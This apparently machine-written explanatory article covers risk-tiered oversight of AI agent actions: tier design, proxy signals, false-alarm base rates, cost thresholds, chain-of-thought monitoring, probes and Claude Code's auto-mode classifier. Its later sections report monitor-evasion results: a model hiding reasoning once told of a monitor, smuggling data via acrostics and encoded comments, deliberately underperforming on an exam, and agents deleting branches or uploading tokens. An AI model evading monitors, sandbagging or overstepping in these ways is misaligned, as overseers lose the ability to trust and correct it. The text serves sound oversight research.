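# Tiered oversight of AI agent actions by risk level when the agent's internal state cannot be observed

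## Tiers, cheap signals and the two kinds of error

Tiered oversight sorts an AI agent's actions by risk and gives each tier a different amount of scrutiny. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using tools, for example to run commands, edit files, call other programs over the network or send messages. Each use of a tool is a tool call, and each call the agent proposes or carries out counts as one action. The agent works in a loop in which a language model reads the task and the results so far, picks a tool and its arguments, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it judges the task finished. Even a simple request such as "find out why this test fails" may need dozens of turns of this loop, most of them spent reading files.

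Most agent activity is routine. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls that customers made through the programming interface for the company's Claude models. Nearly half were for software engineering. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% seemed to have a person involved somewhere. These figures are estimates, because Claude classified the calls and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking them by hand.

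One person cannot review every action of a busy agent. If an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and each decision takes twenty seconds, the reviewer needs almost 28 hours a day. People who face a constant stream of requests also begin to approve them without reading, which AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, calls "rubber-stamp approvals". Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, probably in part because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply.

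Requiring no advance approval has the opposite defect of letting irreversible actions through unchecked. In a sample of a million calls, the 0.8% that cannot be undone amount to about 8,000 actions, and a log of them is little help afterwards.

In May 2026, Singapore hosted an international exchange at which AI developers, researchers and government institutes discussed common principles for managing agents. Under the principle on human oversight, people should make structured decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, because they cannot approve each step of a long chain. Oversight can include approval in advance, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted review.

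### The usual tiers

Designs differ in their labels, but most of them come down to some version of these four tiers.

| Tier | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run and log | The action runs at once and leaves a record | Reading a source file in the project |
| Run under monitoring | The action runs while a person or a program checks it and can stop or undo it | Changing a setting in a test environment that keeps the old version |
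| Ask a person | The action waits for approval | Emailing a customer |
| Block | The action does not run | Deleting the backups of a live database |

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has three tiers for permitted actions: autonomous, notify and approve. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a program that intercepts tool calls and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, review or block. Actions marked "allow" or "warn" go ahead, and either a person or a second automatic policy can review those marked "review".

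The order of the checks matters more than the labels. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), rules that forbid actions come first and override everything else, rules that permit actions come next, and anything neither set covers goes to a person. A person therefore reviews actions that no designer foresaw. Allowing everything that isn't forbidden is faster, but it lets these actions through.

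There is no settled rule for which tier an action belongs in. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lets low-risk reads proceed with logging and requires the owner's fresh approval for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments. Few designers would dispute that list, but low-risk writes are less clear. Amazon's page with the three tiers treats low-risk, reversible actions as autonomous, while AWS's security guidance lets only reads run unattended and calls for one reviewer for a low-risk write. A small, easily undone edit would therefore need review only under the security guidance.

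All this concerns single actions, but whole systems can be graded too. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can oversee, intervene in and interrupt high-risk systems. That kind of grade covers everything a system does, so it is too coarse for deciding which of today's 5,000 actions someone should review. Even a high-risk system mostly performs harmless reads, and a simple email summariser that also has permission to send can do real damage with one call. Operators can still use the system's grade to decide which tools the agent gets and how strict its checks are.

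### Signals that are cheap to read

The gate is the check that assigns an action to a tier before execution. It must work quickly and use few resources, and it cannot observe the agent's intentions, so it relies on proxy signals, which are observable facts about the action that stand in for those intentions. Five such signals recur.

An action is reversible if someone can undo it, which depends as much on the surroundings as on the command. A deleted file is easy to restore if a version-control system holds a copy, but its loss can be disastrous if no copy exists. Designers can therefore sometimes make an action reversible by changing its surroundings. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, advises that agents that manage servers should submit their changes as proposals to a shared repository where possible, so that each change is reviewed, recorded and reversible.

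Blast radius is how much damage an action could do if it goes wrong, and to whose property. The tool's name is a poor guide to it. Podala Narasimha gives an example from Kubernetes, software that runs services across a cluster of machines. An ordinary command that sets how many copies of a service are running can cause an outage if the number is set to zero in production. His sample policy lets an agent change the number, but rejects zero and forbids deletion outright. To enforce this policy, a gate has to check the command's arguments as well as the tool's name.

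The destination of data also matters. A request to a server inside the company and a request to an unknown address abroad may differ only by a string in the command. The agent's earlier actions in the session matter too. Podala Narasimha adopts a rule of thumb that the programmer Simon Willison popularised and Meta formalised: serious harm usually requires a session that combines exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data or powers, and a way to send something out or change something. If any one of these is missing, a successful attack can do much less. An outgoing request is therefore a stronger warning after the agent has read a password file than before.

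It is hard to establish whether the user authorised an action, because an agent's permissions can cover things the user never intended. A user who lets an agent manage a calendar has technically let it cancel every meeting. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, recommends that tools separate what an agent may do from what the user meant it to do. It also recommends distinguishing the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. Without that distinction, an agent that is refused permission to delete a folder might reasonably try emptying it.

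The last of the five is the agent's track record. The Singapore principle allows approval requirements to loosen as an agent demonstrates reliability. AWS permits a narrower version, in which a reviewer approves a command pattern once and later commands that match it run without further approval. AWS wants each approval tied to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, and rules out approvals for a whole type of operation. It also wants riskier operations to be either ineligible or regularly reconfirmed.

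The gate's decision can also depend on circumstances such as the time of day, the frequency of requests and recent anomalies. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or support ticket that an agent will read, can also sway a language model that grades the agent's requests. AWS therefore uses fixed rules to make the final decision on an action's tier and treats a model's assessment as optional advice.

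### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Because the signals are only stand-ins, the gate will make two kinds of mistakes. Its false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. With more than two tiers, the medical terms undertriage and overtriage fit better. Undertriage sends a serious case to too low a tier, and overtriage sends a minor case to too high a tier. For example, a payment to a stranger's account is undertriaged if it runs under monitoring when it should have waited for approval, even though it received some oversight.

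If the base rate (the share of all actions that are harmful) is low, a gate with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and the gate misses 10% of the harmful actions and stops 1% of the harmless ones. It catches 9 harmful actions and lets 1 through, but it also stops about 100 of the 9,990 harmless actions. The reviewer therefore receives about 109 alarms, of which 9, or about one in twelve, are real.

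Raising the detection rate hardly helps. If the gate caught all 10 harmful actions, the reviewer would find 10 real alarms among 110. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would instead leave 9 real alarms among 19. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that watches networks for break-ins.

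The same thing happens with detectors for agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines programs that judge from an agent's whole run whether an attacker has taken it over. One of them scores 0.879 on a common measure of ranking ability, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When 2% of the runs are attacks, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, the paper calculates a precision (the share of alerts that are real) of 0.40%, or roughly 249 false alerts for every true one. Precision also depends on the kind of harmless run. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were of a kind the detector more easily mistakes for attacks.

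*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from several safety monitors concerned safe runs. This differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm and could be far lower. The share of alarms that are false would rise if those monitors watched a stream in which unsafe runs were rarer than in the test data. A stricter cutoff would not easily fix the problem, because false and true alarms often received similar scores.

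### Where the boundaries fall

Error rates alone do not tell a designer where one tier should end and the next begin. For that the errors need prices. Leave the human reviewer aside for a moment and compare three options for a single action, using these quantities:

- p, the probability that the action is harmful
- L, the loss if harm occurs
- m, the cost of monitoring the action
- d, the share of the loss that monitoring averts, by stopping the action in time or undoing it
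- B, the cost of blocking a harmless action, in lost work and delay

Running the action unmonitored has an expected loss of pL. Monitoring it has an expected loss of m + p(1 − d)L, where m is the overhead of monitoring and p(1 − d)L is the expected loss that monitoring fails to prevent. Blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p)B, because blocking does damage only when the action was harmless.

Each boundary lies where two of these costs are equal. Free running and monitoring cost the same when pL = m + p(1 − d)L, which gives p = m/(dL). Monitoring and blocking cost the same when m + p(1 − d)L = (1 − p)B, which gives p = (B − m)/((1 − d)L + B). If d = 0.8 and, in the same currency, L = 10,000, m = 2 and B = 50, the lower boundary is 2/8,000, or 1 in 4,000, and the upper boundary is 48/2,050, or about 2.3%. Monitoring is the cheapest choice between these two boundaries.

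| Probability of harm | Run freely | Monitor | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2.2 | 50 |
| 1 in 200 | 50 | 12 | 49.75 |
| 1 in 20 | 500 | 102 | 47.5 |

Without monitoring, a single boundary would separate running from blocking, at B/(L + B), or about 0.5%. The middle row of the table is very close to this boundary, so running and blocking cost nearly the same, while monitoring costs a quarter as much as either.

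This reasoning predates AI agents. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two threshold probabilities of disease for a doctor who must choose between withholding treatment, ordering a test and treating at once. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* describes how this works in rural Burkina Faso. Where no test exists, a fever is reason enough to treat, because malaria can kill a small child and the drugs are fairly cheap. A rapid test replaces the single treatment threshold with two, and it is worth doing only when the probability of malaria falls between them, because only then could the result change the decision. Monitoring an agent's action serves a similar purpose to the test, except that the action is already under way.

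Of the proxy signals, authorisation and track record mainly affect p, blast radius affects L, and reversibility mostly affects d. If L rises a hundredfold, to a million, both boundaries fall about a hundredfold, and an action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm moves from monitoring to blocking. If monitoring can avert only 10% of the loss, because an email has been sent or a file deleted, the range of p in which monitoring is the best choice shrinks to between 0.2% and 0.53%. When d is below about 4%, that range disappears, and the choice is again between running the action and blocking it.

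Asking a human reviewer is a fourth option. Suppose that asking costs 10 and the reviewer stops 90% of the harm and never refuses a harmless action. Asking then costs 10 + 0.1pL and is the best choice when p is between about 0.8% and 3.8%. Monitoring is better below that range, and blocking is better above it. If the reviewer stops only half of the harm, asking is worse than monitoring at every value of p, so there is no reason to have a review tier. Asking also costs more than 10 when the queue is long. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer in each tier, tracked through the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch.

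### What the formula leaves out

The largest gap is that nobody knows p, the probability that a particular action is harmful. A designer can estimate m and B from invoices and working hours, and can at least roughly estimate L, but has no comparable source for p. An agent's track record is of limited help. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of harm is below 1 in 4,000 takes about 12,000 harmless actions in a row, all under the same conditions the agent will face later. If the model or the kind of task changes, those actions may no longer be good evidence.

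Asking the agent for the number is risky because a small bias in its answer can make it hand over decisions far too rarely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that an agent with accurate estimates of its own reliability should hand a decision to a person whenever its chance of being right falls below 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error). With the figures above, 10 and 10,000, that threshold is 99.9%. An agent that overrates itself by one percentage point would then ask only when its true chance of error exceeds 1.1%, eleven times the proper limit of 0.1%.

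Real biases are larger than that. The two researchers tested eight language models, none near today's frontier, on decisions such as whether a loan application would succeed or whether readers would find a comment toxic. The models' estimates of their own accuracy averaged 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. They were making yes-or-no predictions rather than tool calls, so the figures do not apply directly to agent actions.

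In the same experiments, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one small model to read a stated accuracy, compute the expected cost and decide. It then almost always chose correctly, even on a kind of task it had not seen in training. When they removed the stated accuracy, the model made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%. The arithmetic of tiers is easy to teach, but the accuracy figure it requires is missing in practice.

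The formula also evaluates each action separately, although many small harms can add up. Suppose an agent issues 500 refunds of 20 each, with a 5% chance that it has misread the refund policy. The expected loss on a single refund is 1 and monitoring it costs 2, so every refund goes through unmonitored. But if the agent has misread the policy, all 500 refunds are wrong and the loss is 10,000. Checking the first ten would have cost 20 and would very probably have exposed the error. A per-action calculation misses this benefit because it counts only what a check saves on the refund being checked. Data access raises a similar problem, since an agent may read a hundred records that are harmless individually but together identify a person.

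*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one version of this mathematically. In its model, unreviewed errors lead to further errors, so the expected harm of an unreviewed action rises from h to h(1 + βa), where a is the share of actions that run without review and β sets how fast errors spread. If β is zero, the best policy is to review every action when h exceeds the cost of a review, c, and none otherwise. If β is positive and h is below c, the best value of a can lie between 0 and 1, at a = (c − h)/(2βh). In the book's example of a low-stakes agent, where h is a third of c, this value is 0.78, so about a fifth of actions are reviewed, whereas none would be if β were zero. According to the book, the result depends on parameters that any reader can change.

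Action budgets are a cruder remedy. One of the threats Podala Narasimha lists is an agent that repeatedly restarts a service while trying to repair it, though each restart is harmless enough by itself. He proposes limiting the rate of actions, capping the total and cutting the agent off when it goes over. These limits work without an estimate of p, but somebody still has to choose them.

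## What can be judged when the agent's internal state is hidden

The probability that an action is harmful is hard to know because it depends largely on the agent's internal state. Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers switches off an alert. It could run the same command because the alert has misfired for weeks, because the agent wrongly believes the alert belongs to a service that no longer exists, or because an attacker has hijacked the agent with planted instructions and its next step is to copy the customer database.

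An agent's aims, knowledge and confidence can fail separately. A well-meaning agent with a false belief can delete the wrong folder. A hijacked agent may have its facts right and no doubts. An agent that guesses correctly should still have asked first. A gate that relies only on the agent's stated confidence might catch the guessing agent, but it would let the hijacked one through.

How much an overseer can see depends on who runs the model. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text, and the chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act.

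| Who is looking | Activations | Chain of thought | Outputs and tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, on its own systems | Yes | In full | Yes |
| A company running a downloadable model on its own machines | Yes | In full | Yes |
| A company renting a closed model | No | Often only a summary | Yes |
| The owner of an outside system that the agent contacts | No | No | Only the requests that arrive |

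Even a summary of the agent's reasoning may be missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of the company's flagship model, includes results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In long simulated cyber tasks, AISI found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries did not reach it through the ordinary user API, so a customer who planned to check them would often have had none to check.

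### Hidden action

Economists call a similar problem hidden action, or moral hazard. Suppose the owner of a machine hires a repairman but cannot see how carefully he works. The owner sees only how long the machine runs before it breaks down, which depends on luck as well as care. If the repairman's pay depends on the running time, he has a reason to take care, but bad luck can also lower his pay.

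Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when it helps to base an agent's pay on a second signal as well as the outcome. In one of his examples, a machine can fail because of a part its repairman controls or one he doesn't. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control.

The general result concerns an outcome x, an extra signal y and a hidden action a. The extra signal is worthless if the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors:

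f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

The action appears only in the second factor and y only in the first, so once the owner knows x, y adds no information about what the repairman did. If the probability does not factor in this way, some contract that uses y leaves both sides strictly better off. This is true however noisy y is, because the pay can depend on y so slightly that the added risk is negligible.

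Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), illustrates the result with burglary insurance. Suppose good locks make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes. A break-in is then evidence about the customer's precautions, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence. The insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and cover the rest of the loss, however large.

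The theorem treats the signal as free, and Holmström points out that it does not establish how valuable the signal is. The value may be very small. The theorem also relies on a mathematical shortcut that considers only small changes in the worker's effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that the theorem may fail when this shortcut is invalid. Even then, a signal that meets a stronger, "global" test of informativeness has positive value, except in knife-edge cases.

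A gate also differs from a contract because pay can change by small amounts, while an action either moves to another tier or stays where it is. Suppose the only choices are to run, monitor or block an action, with the boundaries worked out earlier at a 1 in 4,000 and about a 2.3% chance of harm. If an action has a 1 in 200 chance of harm, a signal that doubles or halves that chance is informative, but it has no value for this gate because the action should be monitored either way.

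Holmström also considers looking for the extra signal only when the outcome is bad enough. This loses some information but avoids looking every time. A gate does much the same when it runs a slow, resource-intensive check only on actions that a lighter check flags as suspicious. Checking at random also saves effort, and customs and tax authorities rely on it.

### Informed oversight

In Holmström's basic model, the only thing the worker knows that the owner doesn't is how hard he worked. An AI agent may know much more than its overseer. The overseer must then judge an output without knowing what its producer knew, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the informed oversight problem. For example, if an overseer wants original art and the AI copies an obscure painting, the overseer can't tell, however good its taste, because it doesn't know which of millions of pictures to compare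 it with.

Arbital's encyclopaedia entry *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. A producer A makes an output y, and an overseer B gives it a reward B(y), which should reflect the output's true value U(y). The producer has a reason to aim at the true value only if B(y) estimates U(y) as well as the producer could with everything it knows. The overseer can fall short of this even if it is smarter than the producer.

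The entry gives two examples that matter for gates. In one, the producer fills in part of a Sudoku, and the overseer wants to know whether that part belongs to a full solution. In the other, the producer draws a cat, and the overseer wants to know whether the picture contains a secret message. A comment on the entry notes that the Sudoku producer can prove this by sharing its full solution. One can also prove that a picture contains a secret message, but there is no such short proof that it contains none.

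Requiring an agent to justify its actions helps most with checking authorisation and much less with finding hidden defects. Before issuing a refund, for example, an agent can attach the customer's request and the relevant clause of the refund policy, and a gate can stop any refund that comes without them. But an agent cannot attach comparable proof that the 2,000 lines of code it submits contain no back door.

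One proposed remedy is to let the overseer see the producer's thinking as well as its output. Arbital objects that the overseer would then need to understand something about how the producer's mind works, which is also the difficulty with reading activations. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* suggests accepting that detection will be rare and raising the penalty to match, as with random audits. If the overseer catches a forbidden action only once in 1,000 times, the penalty must exceed 1,000 times the gain. But the penalty works through rewards during training. A gate that checks the actions of an already trained agent can stop an action, but it usually has no such penalty to impose.

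Theories of human control have often assumed that the AI's internal state is not hidden. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, points out that earlier theoretical work on whether an AI would let people switch it off assumed that people know everything the AI knows.

### A limit on every gate

A given signal sets an exact limit on how well a gate can perform. Suppose the signal, X, takes one of three values. The second and third columns of the table show how often each value occurs among harmless and harmful actions, respectively. The last column shows the chance that an action with that value is harmful, if 10 in every 10,000 actions are harmful.

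| Value of X | Harmless actions | Harmful actions | Ratio, harmful to harmless | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 30% | 1/3 | 0.03% |
| Medium | 8% | 40% | 5 | 0.5% |
| High | 2% | 30% | 15 | 1.5% |

Let b(x) be the share of harmless actions with value x, and h(x) the share of harmful ones. A gate is a rule that stops an action with some probability φ(x) after seeing x. The share of harmful actions it catches is the sum of φ(x)h(x) over all values, and the share of harmless actions it stops is the sum of φ(x)b(x). Subtracting the two gives:

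caught − stopped = Σ φ(x) · [h(x) − b(x)]

Since φ(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the gate stops every action whose value is more common among harmful actions than among harmless ones, and lets all others run. Here the gate stops the medium and high values, which gives (40 − 8) + (30 − 2) = 60 percentage points. It stops 70% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, and no other rule based on X can produce a larger difference.

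This maximum is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them: (60 + 32 + 28) / 2 = 60. Stopping only the high value gives 30 − 2 = 28 points, and stopping everything gives 100 − 100 = 0. A more capable model in the gate may come closer to the maximum, but it can't exceed it if X is its only input. Raising the maximum requires another signal that differs between harmful and harmless actions in a way that X doesn't already capture, much as in Holmström's theorem.

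The best gate to build depends on the costs, and it isn't always the one with the largest difference. Out of 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, the gate with the largest difference raises 7 true alarms and 999 false ones, while a gate that stops only the high value raises 3 true alarms and about 200 false ones. With the figures used earlier, including a reviewer who costs 10 and stops 90% of the harm, actions with a low or medium value should run under monitoring and those with a high value should wait for the reviewer. This saves an average of about 0.14 per action compared with monitoring everything, so a signal that costs more than that to compute isn't worth having.

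If harmful actions look exactly like harmless ones, as with the command that switches off the alert, the two distributions are the same and the limit is zero. A gate that catches 30% of the harmful actions must then also stop 30% of the harmless ones, which is no better than stopping 30% of all actions at random.

The limit falls in proportion to the share of harmful actions that perfectly imitate harmless ones. If half of them do so and the other half follow the table, the limit falls from 60 points to 30. Training can make harmful actions harder to distinguish from harmless ones without any intent to deceive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which concerns agents that carry out AI safety research, argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A training process that rewards work reviewers approve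 removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the rest.

Watching several actions can help. A monitor could raise an alarm if either of two actions has a medium or high value. If each of a hijacked agent's actions independently follows the harmful column, this monitor catches 91% of hijacked agents and stops 19% of normal ones, and the limit rises to 72 points. Most of this gain disappears if the hijacked agent behaves normally for 1,000 steps and takes one harmful action.

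The limit applies to telling harmful actions from harmless ones, which a gate doesn't always have to do. It can hold every deletion of a live database for approval, whatever the agent's reasons, because a mistake could do so much damage. Reversibility and blast radius help identify such actions even when they provide no evidence about the agent's aims. However, the reviewer also sees all the harmless deletions.

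### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought can help distinguish two actions that look alike, because an agent may write down why it is switching off an alert. OpenAI measured how much this helps by having a second model monitor an agent and answer questions about what it had done, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task. Depending on the test, the monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final outputs, or everything. Monitors that saw the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs.

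In the same tests, monitors did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, at most lengths of reasoning. This was true both of monitors that read only the chain of thought and of those that saw everything. Most of the gap arose because Astra writes less reasoning, and more often none at all, but some of it remained when the lengths matched. In one set of health questions, information the testers had added shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the rule. OpenAI does not consider Astra's wording proof of deliberate concealment.

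Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models odd instructions about their reasoning, such as to alternate capital and small letters. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk with a ceramic mug and still answered correctly.

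AISI found that Astra can solve longer competition mathematics problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The problem length at which a model succeeds half the time rose from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. AISI also did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to attack a decoy server. When Astra wasn't told about a monitor, a monitor that read only its chain of thought caught every successful attack. When a message told Astra that such a monitor was in place, without asking it to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, and some of those it missed contained no written reasoning. A monitor that also read Astra's actions still caught them all.

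In a further test, OpenAI asked Astra to solve hard mathematics problems in secret while doing a programming job, and to hide the answers in the code. The problems needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of work. Astra could solve them, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics always detected it. OpenAI concludes that evasion may be largely confined to misbehaviour that needs little reasoning. That limit only partly helps a gate, because deleting a backup or sending a file to a stranger takes very little reasoning.

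OpenAI can reasonably say in its defence that the worst results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that its other tests suggest Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, a drop in flags is harder to interpret when the model also reveals less.

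The decline may continue. According to Gizmodo, a mid-2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents. Fortune (2026) reports concern about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers more than once and so do more computation before writing anything. The experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra than about competitors taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants an industry-wide standard.

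Given this evidence, a gate has good reason to move an action to a stricter tier if the agent's chain of thought reveals a harmful purpose, such as disabling an alert to avoid detection. Lowering the tier because the reasoning is innocent or empty would rest on weak grounds.

### Probes and stated confidence

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input instead of text. To build one, a developer collects examples of the state they want to detect, such as answers a model gave when instructed to deceive, along with ordinary honest answers. They record the activations for both groups and fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum separates the groups. Applying the same weights to the agent's activations while it works gives a score.

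Running a simple probe takes very little compute. If a layer of the network has 8,000 activations, the probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token. A separate reviewing model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion, a million times as many. A developer could therefore run a probe on every action and use the reviewing model only for actions with high probe scores.

A probe could also raise the best accuracy a gate can achieve. A gate that sees only actions cannot distinguish two identical commands, but the network may have computed different things before issuing them. It is harder to know whether a particular probe has found the right difference. Developers have few confirmed cases of real misconduct, so they usually train probes on staged situations, and a probe may learn to recognise the staging.

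OpenAI names activation monitoring as one possible replacement for what the chain of thought no longer reveals. But its monitorability tests of Astra compare only monitors that read reasoning, actions or both, so they do not measure what activation monitoring would add. A company that rents Astra cannot measure this itself, because it has no access to the activations.

Anyone can ask an agent how confident it is. The models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested were mostly overconfident, but that alone doesn't make their answers useless. Suppose an agent claims 99% confidence when it is right 90% of the time, and 95% when it is right 60% of the time. A gate with a good record of past results can convert each claim to the true figure. Relabeling a signal's values doesn't change the total variation distance. But the signal is useless if the agent always claims 95%.

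Even a perfectly calibrated confidence estimate shows only how likely the agent is to succeed at what it is trying to do, not whether that goal is legitimate. A hijacked agent could truthfully report that it is 99% sure of copying the customer database.

### Judging actions alone

One argument for ignoring the agent's reasoning is that agents cause harm through their actions, which every operator can record. Reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and presented the change as a narrow, permitted test alongside genuine work. A monitor with access to everything let it pass. The auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, avoids this kind of persuasion by hiding the agent's reasoning from the classifier that judges its actions.

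Reasoning can also cause false alarms. In the coding tests, monitors flagged some harmless runs by Sol because its chain of thought mentioned shortcuts it had tried and then undone.

Code review shows how much a reviewer can judge from an agent's outputs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a model that OpenAI trained to review proposed code changes. They argue that checking code can take less computation than writing it, because finding a correct change may require a broad search, while a few well-chosen tests often expose a flawed one. Even with a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code, the model found a large share of the serious problems that people had already confirmed. It worked better when it could open the whole project and run the code than when it saw only the changed lines.

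By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. It commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to edits, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people.

These figures show that many of the comments were useful, but they do not measure the reviewer's false-negative rate. The test of checking on a small budget included only problems that people had already found, and cutting the budget reduced the reviewer's performance more on AI-written code than on human code. Trębacz and colleagues accepted some extra misses to keep false alarms down, since developers stop using a noisy tool. They warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee. The writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so the team also watches for signs that the model is learning to avoid its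 own checks.

Some misconduct leaves almost no evidence in an agent's actions. In another of its tests, OpenAI prompted Astra to deliberately do badly on a multiple-choice exam about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also has access to the model's reasoning, caught almost none of these cases. A specialised monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of them in Sol, but fewer than 11% in Astra when Astra was also prompted to evade detection.

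Good results from action-only monitors can also be misleading. Such monitors did better on Astra than on Sol, but in one test this was because Astra hid information clumsily. Both models smuggled out the same confidential figures. Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler means such as acrostics and image metadata. OpenAI sees no sign that Astra was trying less hard to hide them.

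The best evidence to monitor depends on the type of misconduct. In the general tests, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions. In the sabotage tests, where Astra was told to disable monitoring or copy protected files without being detected, monitors that could see its actions did significantly better than those that read only its reasoning. A sensitive monitor that saw both missed almost nothing. A company that rents its model and sees only tool calls can therefore still build a useful gate for deletions, payments and outgoing data, but it is far less likely to notice when an agent does a job badly on purpose.

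## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier in place of permission prompts

Claude Code's auto mode is a gate that relies almost entirely on the agent's actions. Claude Code, which runs in a programmer's terminal or editor, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file, but users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users who wanted fewer prompts could run the agent in a sandbox, which needs new configuration for each new capability, or turn off permission checks. In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it as a research preview for Team plan customers, who had to switch it on.

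Anthropic keeps a log of its own agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, separate lines of work in a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a production database. These agents were trying to help but did more than the user wanted, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch this behaviour and honest mistakes, such as assuming that a shared resource is a test copy. It also expects the classifier to stop some hijacked agents, because blocking an action prevents the harm whatever the motive.

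### From the allowlist to the classifier

In the March design, each action passed through a fixed series of checks. Claude Code first checked the action against an allowlist of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. Users could add rules for actions that should always run, but Claude Code suspended any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code when it entered auto mode. For example, it suspended a rule that allowed every Python script but kept one that allowed only a code formatter. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of overly broad rules will always be incomplete.

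File edits inside the project directory also ran without a check. Sending each one to a classifier would slow routine coding, and users can review the edits afterwards through version control. Everything else went to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations elsewhere on the machine.

The classifier was a Claude Sonnet 4.6 model that worked in two stages. The first was a fast filter that output a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Actions that passed the filter ran. For flagged actions, the model received the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Only the final instruction differed, so the second stage could reuse most of the computation from the first.

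Both stages applied more than twenty block rules, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Overwriting a repository's history, sending internal data outside |
| Weakening security | Turning off logging, changing the agent's own permissions |
| Crossing trust boundaries | Running code from an unknown repository, searching for usable passwords |
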